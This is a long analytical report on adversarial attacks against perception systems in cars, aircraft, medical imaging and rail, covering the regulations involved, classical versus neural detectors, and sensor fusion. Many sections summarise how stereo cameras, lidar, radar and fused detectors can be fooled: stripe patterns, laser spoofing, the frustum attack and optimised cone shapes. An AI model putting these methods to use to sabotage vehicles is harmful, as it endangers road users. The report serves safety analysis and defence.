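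The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, in which evidence about data and training makes up for the missing link between requirements and code. The applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions, tests the trained network on data not used in training, and then checks that the version installed on the aircraft's hardware behaves as the trained network did.

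The results also have to feed into the aircraft's safety assessment, and EASA suggests how in a concept paper of March 2024. The applicant measures the network's errors on test data and adds a statistical margin, because performance in service may be worse. The applicant then converts the result into a probability of failure, works out how later processing changes that probability, and looks for operating conditions in which errors cluster.

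A simple version of the margin shows how much data this takes. If a network makes no errors on n independent test images, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about

3 / n.

If a network classified a million test images without an error, that would put its error rate below three in a million. At 30 frames a second, that still allows an error about every three hours. Aviation rules generally require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. A test set of practical size therefore can't justify relying on a network's individual outputs, and the rest of the aircraft has to catch its errors.

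As with cars, error rates on test images set no limit on errors under attack. EASA's concept paper covers attacks separately, under information security. Under its guidance, applicants should consider "evasion" attacks, meaning adversarial examples, document a defence, and verify that it works.

EASA doesn't expect a perfect defence. The concept paper acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that a machine learning system's protection may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. It advises designers to build systems that fail safely under unforeseen attacks. An applicant whose network can be fooled could therefore satisfy the guidance if the aircraft stays safe when that happens.

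None of this was binding law in September 2026. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, which its consultation page describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

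The guidance has moved from AI that assists people to AI that acts without them. The 2024 paper covered systems that help a pilot or controller or act under human oversight. EASA (2026) then published a draft that extends to advanced automation, where the human user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. The industry bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) have been preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that would give manufacturers a recognised process for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning.

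In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed uses of AI that companies were exploring, including assistance to aircrew and air traffic controllers, drone operations and predictive maintenance. It expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and named no neural perception system that it had approved. In 2020, Airbus completed a series of test flights in which an airliner took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition, but permission for experimental flights is not approval to carry passengers that way.

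The same paper gives EASA's reasons for caution. Performance depends heavily on data, the requirements can't fully describe the system's behaviour, and people may trust its outputs too much or too little. Systems may also be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality, cyber threats and model updates. EASA includes attacks among these concerns but doesn't give them special emphasis.

### Medicine has attackers with a motive

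In 2019 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* that medicine was unusually exposed to adversarial attacks because the people who supply the data may profit from altering it. American doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes to increase what insurers pay them. If an insurer used a network to check whether a skin lesion justified surgery, a dishonest clinic could alter the photograph slightly so that the network would classify a harmless mole as cancer. A drug company could similarly alter scans to improve the results of a trial.

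This attack avoids two of the main obstacles to an attack on the road. The clinic already handles the image file, so it doesn't have to break into anything, and the pattern doesn't have to survive changes of distance or light. The clinic also has a reason to keep the change invisible, because a human auditor may look at the picture later. Gilmer and colleagues had found no compelling real case in which attackers would need imperceptible changes, and insurance fraud comes closer to one than anything involving road signs. Even so, a clinic could instead submit a photograph of another patient's tumour, which requires no machine learning.

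Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that a clinic could not edit the file later without detection. The fingerprint would not reveal changes made to what is in front of the camera, so it would not protect a car from a sticker on a sign.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most imaging software before sale. Since 2023 the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit cybersecurity information, including a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, and the FDA can refuse an application that lacks it. Draft guidance on AI from January 2025 lists model evasion among the threats developers should consider.

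These requirements have not kept neural networks out of medicine. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology. Most such devices advise a doctor who also sees the image, and many reached the market because the FDA judged them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. That comparison gives an examiner little reason to ask how well a new network resists attack, unless the question comes up in the cybersecurity review.

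### Rail needs to see a long way ahead

Driverless metros have run for decades without neural perception, because fences and platform doors keep people off the track. An ordinary railway is open to fallen trees, animals and trespassers, and the driver watches for them. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so a camera system that replaced the driver would have to recognise obstacles much farther away than a car does.

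From 2022 to 2024, a German consortium led by Siemens ran safe.trAIn, a project on driverless regional trains. Much of the work was on how to argue that a neural obstacle detector is safe enough for rail approval, since existing procedures had been developed for conventional software. Railways are used to dealing with sabotage, but someone who wants to stop or derail a train can already put an object on the line, so a pattern that fools a camera would add little to what they can do.

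### Which regimes cause delay

| Sector | Approval before use | How attacks on perception enter | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | No federal approval; permits in some states | As a possible defect after sale | In force |
| Cars, EU | Yes | Through the safety case, if the assessor raises them | UN rules adopted in June 2026 |
| Aviation, EU | Yes | Guidance names evasion attacks | Guidance and proposals |
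| Medical imaging, United States | Yes, for most products | Draft guidance names evasion attacks | Cybersecurity law in force |
| Medical imaging, EU | Yes | Article 15 of the AI Act | Applies from August 2028 |
| Rail, EU | Yes | Through future rail rules | No date set |

Aviation and rail rules hold back neural perception the most. In both, the stated reason is that developers can't yet show by accepted methods that a network is safe enough, which would be true even if nobody had ever attacked one. European car approval may also have caused some delay, since a driverless car could not get international approval before rules for it existed. US federal law causes almost no delay before sale.

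Fear of attack also does not explain the differences between sectors. Neural networks have much the same weakness in every sector, yet medicine, where attackers have the clearest financial motive, has approved far more products than aviation. Whether a human checks the output explains the differences better. A radiologist can look at the scan again, and a driver is supposed to watch the road, but a driverless train has nobody on board to notice a missed obstacle.

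Authorities rarely publish the applications they turn down, and a company that expects a refusal may never apply, so some products may have failed because of adversarial weakness without any public record. The clearest documented delay connected with adversarial examples is the delay in applying the AI Act's requirements. Until August 2028, a company can put a new scan-reading network on the European market without meeting Article 15.

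## Could perception without neural networks do the job?

The evidence that aviation and rail authorities ask for may be easier to produce for older perception methods. Engineers built perception systems without neural networks for decades, and in most of them a person can say what each step is for. A developer worried about adversarial examples could go back to those methods if they were accurate enough and harder to fool.

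### A pedestrian as a pattern of edges

Pedestrian detectors used to rely on hand-designed features. The best known, from 2005, is the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG. A HOG detector slides a window of 64 by 128 pixels across the image and checks each position for a person. It repeats this on resized copies of the image to find people who appear larger or smaller.

Inside each window, the software measures how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and, for each cell, adds up the strength of the edges in each of nine directions. It then adjusts these totals for local contrast, which produces a list of 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier detects a pedestrian if the weighted sum of these numbers exceeds a threshold. Finally, the software removes overlapping boxes so that each person has only one.

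The weights come from training on examples, so this is still machine learning. Developers train such a detector in stages, adding its false alarms to the training set each time (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2020, *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection*). It differs from a neural network in that a person chose what to measure. Later versions replaced the weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees, but the best ones in 2014 still needed only ten kinds of measurement: six edge directions, edge strength, and three colour values.

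Fixed features make mistakes easier to explain. In 2013, Vondrick and colleagues at MIT reconstructed pictures from HOG features alone. In the reconstructions, many false detections looked like the object the detector was meant to find, because a piece of background happened to have similar edges. Better training would probably not have removed those errors, since the features had already discarded the information needed to tell the background from the object.

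### Level in 2014, far behind by 2019

The Caltech benchmark, a set of urban driving videos, allows a direct comparison. Its main test counts pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and no more than about a third hidden. The score is the share of these pedestrians that a detector misses, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. Even the strictest setting would produce 18 false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second, so a car could not act on single frames from any of these detectors.

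When adversarial examples became known, neural networks had no advantage on this test. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 40 detectors and found that the best neural and hand-designed ones both missed around 37% of pedestrians. Combining several hand-designed methods reduced this to 22.5%. The paper reported "no clear evidence" that deep networks were good at learning features for pedestrians. So although networks had already won the main image-recognition contest, a carmaker could have avoided them for this task in 2014 without missing more people.

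That soon changed, as these results from Cao and colleagues' survey show.

| Detector | Type | Year | Missed, mostly visible | Missed, heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katamari | Hand-designed | 2014 | 22.5% | 84.4% |
| Checkerboards | Hand-designed | 2015 | 18.5% | 77.5% |
| CompACT-Deep | Partly neural | 2015 | 11.7% | 65.8% |
| TLL-TFA | Neural | 2018 | 7.4% | 28.7% |
| AR-Ped | Neural | 2019 | 6.5% | 48.8% |

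The best hand-designed detector missed nearly three times as many clearly visible pedestrians as the best neural one. The gap matters more for people who are 35 to 80% hidden, such as a child stepping out between parked cars. The hand-designed detector Checkerboards found fewer than a quarter of these pedestrians, while the neural detector TLL-TFA, which also uses earlier frames, found 71%.

Part of the gap exists because few researchers worked on hand-designed detectors after 2016. In 2015 alone, the gap was smaller, 18.5% compared with 11.7%. But neural detectors also did better on a second benchmark, KITTI. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the best hand-designed method scored 60.8 on pedestrians of medium difficulty and the best neural method scored 76.6 (higher is better).

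Speed also favoured networks. Checkerboards took two seconds per image on a graphics processor, far too slow for a moving car. The pedestrian detector that Google researchers described in 2015 ran at 15 frames a second, although it missed 31.1% of pedestrians, more than the best hand-designed methods. The researchers may have accepted lower accuracy at first to get a detector fast enough for a car.

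The Caltech labels are imperfect. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that they count a person walking in an enclosed sky corridor as a pedestrian, though a car has little need to detect that person. By 2020, a neural detector had reduced the miss rate on corrected labels to 2.3%. Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023), in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving*, say their network was the first to beat the human baseline. OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on caltech*, a compilation of published results, lists its miss rate as 0.87%.

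### Signs, gestures and intentions

Conventional methods can recognise standard road signs reasonably well. In a German contest in 2011, competitors classified cropped photographs of 43 kinds of sign. The best group of neural networks was right 99.5% of the time, people averaged 98.8%, and a method based on decision trees and hand-designed features reached 96.1%. The conventional method made about seven times as many errors as the networks. Because the photographs were already cropped, the contest did not test the harder task of finding the signs.

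No hand-written system copes with the variety of signs and signals on an ordinary road. A fixed list of shapes doesn't cover a temporary board saying "Ramp closed, use next exit" or a police officer waving traffic through, and a programmer could write rules for only a few such cases.

Judging intent is harder still. A Kalman filter can estimate that a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb at 1.5 metres a second and predict that they will continue. If the person is standing still, it predicts that they will stay there. A human driver notices that someone is looking over their shoulder at the traffic, or staring at a phone, and adjusts. Developers train networks on these cues because there is no adequate way to write them all down.

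### Spammers attacked linear classifiers first

Attacks on linear classifiers predate those on deep networks. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a message. In 2005, Lowd and Meek tested adding words typical of legitimate email to spam. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past each of two kinds of filter, even when the spammer received no feedback. If the spammer could send trial messages first, 30 words were enough. In September 2013, three months before Szegedy and colleagues published, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, including a linear one.

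A HOG detector uses the same arithmetic as the linear model described earlier, but it adds up edges instead of words. An attacker would have to add or remove edges in the right places, which a printed pattern on clothing could in principle do. The HOG features make single pixels harder to exploit, but an attacker can still push the total across the threshold.

### Distance from two cameras

Stereo matching uses two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. The software first corrects both images so that any point lies on the same row in each. It then takes a small block of pixels from the left image, slides it along that row in the right image, and scores the difference at every position. The position with the lowest difference gives the shift, also called the disparity. The distance is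 then

depth = focal length × baseline / shift,

where the baseline is the gap between the cameras, and both the focal length and the shift are in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 1,000 × 0.12 / 12 = 10 metres.

This simple version is called block matching (BM). A common refinement, semi-global block matching (SGBM), also penalises differences in shift between neighbouring pixels, because most surfaces are continuous.

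Stereo matching can measure the distance to a fallen mattress as easily as to a car, since it doesn't depend on recognising objects. For the same reason, it can't identify whether the object ahead is a mattress or a plastic bag. Its accuracy also falls quickly with distance. In the example above, a one-pixel error turns 10 metres into 10.9, but an object at 40 metres has a shift of only 3 pixels, and measuring that as 2 gives a distance of 60 metres. Stereo matching also doesn't work on blank walls or in darkness, because the images have no detail to match.

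### Stripes that move a car

Repeating patterns cause a different problem. If a surface has identical stripes, a block from the left image matches the right image equally well at several positions, one stripe apart. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n × s),

where C is the difference score for pixel x at shift d, s is the spacing of the stripes in pixels, and n is any whole number. Each wrong match gives a wrong distance, and anyone can calculate it in advance. For a flat striped board that faces the cameras,

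apparent distance = true distance × B / (B + n × w),

where B is the baseline and w is the real width of one repeat, a dark stripe plus a light one. The table applies this to a board 10 metres away with a repeat of 4 centimetres.

| Match | Shift | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two repeats off, n = −2 | 4 pixels | 30 m |
| One repeat off, n = −1 | 8 pixels | 15 m |
| Correct, n = 0 | 12 pixels | 10 m |
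| One repeat off, n = 1 | 16 pixels | 7.5 m |
| Two repeats off, n = 2 | 20 pixels | 6 m |

The ratio of apparent to true distance stays the same as the car approaches, provided that the software keeps choosing the same match. A board that seems to be 7.5 metres away when it is really 10 metres away will seem to be 3.75 metres away when it is really 5. The error doesn't flicker as a chance misreading would, so comparing successive frames won't expose it. Railings 12 centimetres apart would also have a match with no shift, which corresponds to an infinite distance.

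In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in September that an attacker can control which match the algorithm chooses. They trace the weakness to how cameras sample a pattern into pixels and how calibration then adjusts the images, both of which affect that choice. The attack needs only a simple repeating pattern, with no trained model or gradient. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, it made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer, though typical shifts were smaller.

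The classical stereo algorithms BM and SGBM were both vulnerable. So were three neural models that estimate depth from the same pairs of images (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch), a second commercial camera, and a model that combines stereo with lidar. Replacing a neural stereo model with a classical one would therefore not have removed this weakness.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that the team also tested the attack in a driving setting, by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. Half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. At 30 frames a second, that is 15 frames; the tracker described earlier accepts a new object after six. In the CARLA simulator, the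 attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

Overestimating an obstacle's distance by 20 metres could be more dangerous than braking unnecessarily, because the car might not stop in time. The reported driving result concerns false braking, and the larger shift comes from camera tests.

Not every repeated pattern fools a stereo camera. *DepthVanish* tested a patch with a simple repeating pattern, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres, almost exactly the true 7 metres. The paper's own attack depended on optimising the intervals within the pattern. Whether a fence misleads a stereo camera therefore depends on the fence's spacing and on the software.

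These errors also occur naturally. In a forum post titled *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, a developer described robots whose stereo cameras estimated the grilles on a fridge and a door to be much closer than they were. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, said fences can cause the same problem and concluded that the weakness is "a safety problem" even without an attacker.

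#### Lights and illusions

*DoubleStar* (2021) describes another weakness of stereo cameras. An attacker uses projectors to shine strong light at the two cameras. The software matches two different beams, or the bright spots that each causes inside the lens, as if they were a single object, and reports a nearby obstacle where there is none. The attacker can choose the false obstacle's distance by moving the projectors. *DoubleStar* attributes the weakness to depth algorithms' "lack of higher-order perceptions". The matching step only compares brightness, so it can't recognize two separate lamps as a person would.

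Neural depth models have not overcome this limitation. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, designed textures that made neural stereo models report wrong depths and could blend a target into its background. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that visual illusions fooled leading single-camera, stereo and multi-view methods. It proposes using a vision-language model to help decide how much to rely on each of two depth estimates. This corrects geometry by adding a large neural network, which someone who distrusts neural networks would not want.

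#### A defence based on doubt

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the leading existing defences did not stop their attack, and proposed one based on similarity scores, which a stereo algorithm already calculates to measure how well each candidate position matches. On an ordinary surface one position is clearly best, but on a striped surface several score about the same. The new defence uses these scores to detect the ambiguity while the camera is running and to suppress the false depth. The team also made a separate change to the neural models to make them respond differently to repeating patterns.

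The defence addresses the cause, so it should also help with fences and grilles, but it can't always recover the right answer. If the software discards a doubtful distance, the car has a gap in its picture of the road. It needs a rule for handling that gap, because it may hit something if it ignores the gap and will stop at railings if it brakes for every one.

### Lidar points without a network

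A lidar scan produces a cloud of points, and conventional software finds obstacles in it in two steps. It first removes the road, typically by picking three points at random, fitting a flat surface through them, and counting how many other points lie close to that surface. It repeats this many times, then deletes the points on or near the surface with the highest count. It then groups any remaining points that are closer together than, say, half a metre, and draws a box around each group.

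The result is the position and size of every solid thing above the road, including objects that no training set contained. Comparing successive scans gives their speed. But two people standing close together can merge into one group, a low kerb or a tyre may be removed along with the road, and a cloud of spray can look solid. The points also get sparser with distance. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, a person half a metre wide gets about 14 points per row at 10 metres but about 3 at 50 metres.

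An attacker can add points to a lidar scan by firing a laser at the sensor with the right timing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that injecting points without optimising their positions did not fool the neural detector in Baidu's Apollo system. With optimised positions, the attack succeeded in about 75% of attempts. In simulation, a false obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. The network made the attack harder because it rejected clumps of points that didn't look like a vehicle. Software that reports any sufficiently large group of points as an obstacle would probably have accepted them.

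Attackers can also remove points. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo and discard any that seems too close to be real. *You Can't See Me* (2023) exploited this by sending a strong false echo from very short range, which replaced the true one and was then filtered out. In tests with moving vehicles, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts. It happens before the data reaches any detector, so it works equally well against a neural network and a clustering algorithm.

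Such attacks have practical limits. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that spoofing equipment can inject only a limited number of points, within a narrow angle, and that newer lidars have countermeasures. A false object less than 5 metres away, which would cause the hardest braking, remains difficult to create. They think it is more feasible to fake a moving object at medium range, so that the car predicts a collision and brakes. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) describes another variant that makes a real nearby object seem closer or farther away and also works when the car has cameras.

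### Radar and the threshold

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo's delay, which gives distance, and its change in frequency, which gives speed. It works in fog and darkness. The standard method for telling objects from noise compares each reading with the average of its neighbours and reports an object if the reading exceeds that average by a set factor.

An engineer can choose that factor to give a known rate of false alarms. With 16 neighbouring readings and the usual statistical model of noise, a factor of 22 lets noise through about once in a million readings. At 650,000 readings a second, noise causes a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds, and tracking can easily remove these false alarms.

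Radar is poor at telling shapes apart and has a serious weakness with stationary objects. A bridge, a manhole cover and a stopped lorry can all return a strong echo that isn't moving relative to the road. Many driver assistance systems have therefore ignored stationary echoes to avoid braking at every bridge, so they may also ignore a stopped lorry.

The noise calculation does not account for an attacker's transmitter. A false echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds late adds 10 metres to the measured distance. At a security conference in 2016, researchers from Zhejiang University and the company Qihoo 360 showed that jamming the radar of a Tesla Model S made the object in front disappear from the car's display. *MadRadar* (2024), from a team at Duke, describes a device that can create a false vehicle, hide a real one or alter its apparent path, without knowing the target radar's settings in advance.

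Thermal cameras would not solve the problem either. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) reports that heat sources in the surroundings can make them miss real obstacles or show false ones.

### Maps and roadside signals

A car can avoid some perception by using information recorded beforehand. Detailed maps store the positions of lanes, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres. The car works out where it is from satellite signals, or by matching what its sensors detect to the map, and then looks up what should be there. Altering a physical stop sign doesn't change the map's record of it. Some traffic lights also broadcast their colour and the time until it changes, and a digital signature lets the car check that the message comes from the road authority.

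Neither maps nor signals broadcast by junctions help with pedestrians or anything else temporary. A map is wrong from the moment a road crew puts out cones until someone updates it. Only a small share of junctions broadcast signals, so a car that needed them could drive in very few places.

Both also expose the car to other attacks. A car that relies on a map has to know its own position, and satellite signals are weak enough to imitate. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas used counterfeit GPS signals to lead a yacht off course without setting off its alarms. A digital signature makes a traffic light's message hard to forge, unless the attacker controls the equipment that signs it.

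### Failures that an engineer can calculate

Attackers can fool every method described here, and the conventional ones miss more in ordinary use. Their remaining advantage is that engineers can often predict how they will fail.

For the striped board, the formula gives the possible wrong distances, and a designer can use it to rule them out by adding a third camera, so that one pair has a baseline of 12 centimetres and another has 19. A match that is one repeat off gives 7.5 or 15 metres with the first pair, but about 8.3 or 12.7 metres with the second. The true distance, 10 metres, is usually the only one that fits both pairs. Researchers have known this technique since the 1990s, and it needs no training data. Nobody can derive a comparable list of errors for a pedestrian-detection network from its weights.

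Conventional lidar processing has a similar advantage in its grouping step, which looks only at nearby points. In tests of Apollo's neural lidar detector, adding ten random points outside the driving area made it miss an obstacle in 27 of 1,000 trials. In 24 of those, adding a single point to a scan of more than 100,000 was enough. One point can also cause an error in a grouping algorithm if it falls between two objects and joins them, but a stray point many metres from an obstacle can't make that obstacle disappear. An engineer can prove this from the definition of the grouping step. The proof doesn't cover road removal, which uses points from the whole scan.

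For a safety case, that kind of argument may be worth more than a lower error rate measured on test images. But a proof about an algorithm covers only what the algorithm does with the data it receives from the sensor. The grouping algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply if a laser has removed the obstacle's points from that data, and the radar's false alarm rate holds only while the noise fits the statistical model the detector assumes. A developer would still have to argue that attacks on the sensors are rare, or detect them in some other way.

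Being able to explain fully why a detector missed a pedestrian also doesn't protect the pedestrian. If a developer replaced a modern network with the best hand-designed detector, the car would fail to detect many more people every day, and an attacker could still fool it in another way.

Conventional methods work best on their own where the vehicle doesn't need to identify the objects it detects. Driverless trucks in warehouses have long used laser scanners that stop the vehicle when anything enters a zone in front of it, and industrial safety standards include a way to certify them. The trucks are slow, and stopping for a cardboard box causes little disruption. A car that braked for everything solid on a motorway would endanger the traffic behind it, so it has to be able to distinguish a plastic bag from a child.

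## Does combining cameras, lidar and radar solve the problem?

Cameras are best at identifying objects, lidar at measuring distance, and radar at working in fog. Developers combine the sensors so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, and security researchers have often recommended this as a defence against attacks. The recommendation assumes, as *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains, that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once, so at least one always supplies correct data.

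### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector. A camera network draws boxes on the image, and a lidar network draws boxes in three dimensions. The software uses the known positions of the sensors on the car to project each 3D box onto the image, then measures how much it overlaps each camera box. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object, typically with a label from the camera and a distance from the lidar. Apollo and Autoware use fixed rules of this kind. Engineers can replace one detector without changing the other, and can read the rules to see why the car accepted or rejected an object.

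In early fusion, the software combines the sensors' data before detecting any objects. It can combine the raw data or the features, the intermediate numbers a network computes from that data. A common method places camera and lidar features on one grid that represents the road from above, and a single network then detects objects in the grid. This can reveal a distant pedestrian who covers too few pixels and returns too few lidar points for a camera or lidar detector to find alone. According to Khan and colleagues' April 2026 review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, early fusion needs more computing power and very precise alignment between the sensors.

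Suppose an attacker uses a laser to add a false car to the lidar data on an empty road. With late fusion, the lidar detector reports a car and the camera detector reports nothing, so a fusion rule has to resolve the disagreement. The rule receives the same input when a real car is there but a printed pattern hides it from the camera. It therefore can't make the vehicle both ignore the false car and brake for the real one.

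Early fusion produces no separate detections to compare. If the lidar features look like a car and the camera features look like bare road, the network computes a score from both, using weights it learned from recordings in which the sensors nearly always agreed. Nobody wrote a rule for this conflict, so an engineer can't look up what the network will do.

In some designs, the camera detector runs first, and the software then searches the lidar data only in the directions where the camera detected something. A false car in the lidar data on an empty road has no effect, because the software never searches there. For the same reason, the system misses any real object that the camera misses, however clearly it appears in the lidar data.

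### What redundancy is worth

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object only once in a million (1,000 × 1,000).

Independence is a strong assumption, however. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the roof. Heavy spray scatters both daylight and laser pulses, and a dark coat reflects little of either. Both networks may also have learned from the same recordings, with the same labelling mistakes. Let p be the share of objects that each channel misses, and c the share of those misses that come from a cause affecting both channels. Then

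chance that both miss = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)².

With p at one in 1,000 and c at 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about one in 20,000. The small overlap in causes makes the combined system about 50 times more likely to fail than it would be if the failures were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
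| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

At 5%, shared causes account for nearly all the double misses. A third sensor barely changes the figure if the same causes affect it too, so adding a sensor that fails for different reasons helps more than adding another of the same kind.

Separately built systems can fail together, a problem software engineers encountered long before self-driving cars. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

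An attacker tries to increase the share of misses that the two channels have in common. If a malicious object gets past both channels 90% of the time, the channels' misses are no longer independent, because the attacker has designed a common cause. Even if natural misses were independent and both channels missed only one object in a million, one such malicious object in every 900,000 that a car encountered would double the number that both miss.

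### A traffic cone that both detectors miss

Cao and colleagues designed such an object by altering its shape, which affects both camera and lidar. A sticker changes the camera image but has almost no effect on lidar, and previous researchers had aimed lasers at lidars without showing that this also fooled a car's camera detector. The team calculated how small dents and bulges in a digital model of an ordinary traffic cone, one metre tall, would alter both the image and the lidar points. An optimisation routine then moved points on the cone's surface by at most 2 centimetres along each axis to lower both detectors' confidence at once. The routine covered a range of positions so that the cone would stay hidden as a car approached.

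The researchers tested altered cones, benches and children's toy cars on four pairings of camera and lidar detectors taken from Apollo and Autoware. They digitally inserted each object into 100 recorded street scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 mph. All four pairings could detect the ordinary versions. An attack succeeded only if both detectors missed the altered object. This happened in every scene for the cones and benches, and in 91 to 97 of the 100 scenes for the toy cars. Random dents of a similar average size worked in only 8% of scenes, so the attacks succeeded mainly because the shapes were optimised.

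No late-fusion rule can recover an object that neither detector reports. Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 simulator runs at 30 km/h, but always stopped for an ordinary cone. Hitting a plastic cone does little harm, but an attacker could fill it with granite or scatter nails behind it.

The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, the lidar detector missed a full-size altered cube in 107 of 108 scans, but the team lost access to the vehicle before they could test lidar and a camera together. They then built a model road in the laboratory and used a phone camera, a small lidar and a 3D-printed cone at about one-seventh scale. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, whereas the system found an ordinary cone at 19.

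The attacker also had to know both detectors in full. Toy cars designed against one pairing fooled the others about 75% of the time, but the four pairings combined only two lidar models and two camera models, so this is weak evidence about whether the attack would work on another company's car. Cao and colleagues did not test networks that fuse the sensor data early.

They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions, to make the object harder to design. They don't expect radar to make the attack impossible, since an object's shape also affects its radar echo. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues that used objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar together. Radar may be least useful against objects like plastic cones, because plastic reflects radio waves weakly and many systems ignore echoes from stationary objects.

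### False points in line with a real car

The best evidence in favour of fusion comes from tests of lidar spoofing, the injection of false points. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks that place a car-like cluster of points close in front of the victim, regardless of what the camera records. Three of the four fused detectors generally reported a false car less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Detectors that used lidar alone were much easier to fool.

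The researchers then changed where they put the lidar points. A camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. If a real car fills a box in the image, anything inside the pyramid that extends from the camera through that box would appear in the same place. In what the researchers named the frustum attack, after the geometric term for a section of a pyramid, the attacker adds points inside this pyramid, in front of the real car or behind it. The camera's correct detection of the car then seems to confirm the added points.

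In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. The researchers added 20 points in a random cluster about 7 metres behind it. The fused detector reported a car at the false position and none at the real one. Making a car seem farther away than it is may be just as dangerous as hiding it.

The team simulated more than 75 million such cases on seven detectors, four of which used sensor fusion, adding between 2 and 200 points each time. For nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of point count and distance created a false object. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector. But this measure counts the best of many attempts on each car, and an attacker on the road would have to pick a combination without knowing which ones work. Making the real car disappear was harder. At 35 metres, a well-chosen attack removed about half the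 cars for every detector except EPNet.

#### From a false point to a false movement

A false object also has to get through tracking. Hallyburton and colleagues fed their results into a Kalman filter that rejected implausible jumps in position. In a simulated junction, they moved the false points steadily closer over two seconds, and the filter accepted eight of ten detections. It predicted a collision in just over a second with a car that was stationary. In a motorway scene, five false detections over one second made the car ahead seem to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to accelerate towards it.

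They also added points to sensor data recorded in a simulator, ran Apollo on the data, and replayed the commands it produced. The car made an emergency stop in the middle of its lane. In their more limited physical demonstration, they moved false points nearer to and farther from a target car, but neither the laser nor the victim's lidar was moving. Keeping a laser aimed at a sensor on a moving car is still difficult, and few attackers could do it today.

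### Attacking fused networks through the camera alone

*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes an attack on networks that combine camera and lidar features before detection. The researchers hid a vehicle from a fused detector by attaching a printed-style patch to it, altering only the image, even though lidar supplies most of the information about an object's position. The patch goes on the vehicle when the network responds mainly to the part of the image that shows the object, but if the network is sensitive across the whole image, a patch elsewhere in the scene can also work.

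Across six fused models, the attack could lower average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) from 0.824 to 0.353. When it targeted one object, the detector's confidence in that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. The attack did not alter the lidar data, but the network had learned to process camera and lidar features together, so bad camera features could outweigh good lidar features.

Late fusion would leave the lidar detector's bounding box unchanged, and a cautious rule could still make the car brake for it. A developer who adopts early fusion for its accuracy may therefore give up some protection against an attacker who can reach only one sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write in their review of effects on whole vehicles that an error in one sensor affects later stages only if it dominates the fusion step. Early fusion makes it hard to predict when that will happen.

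### Seven studies out of 48

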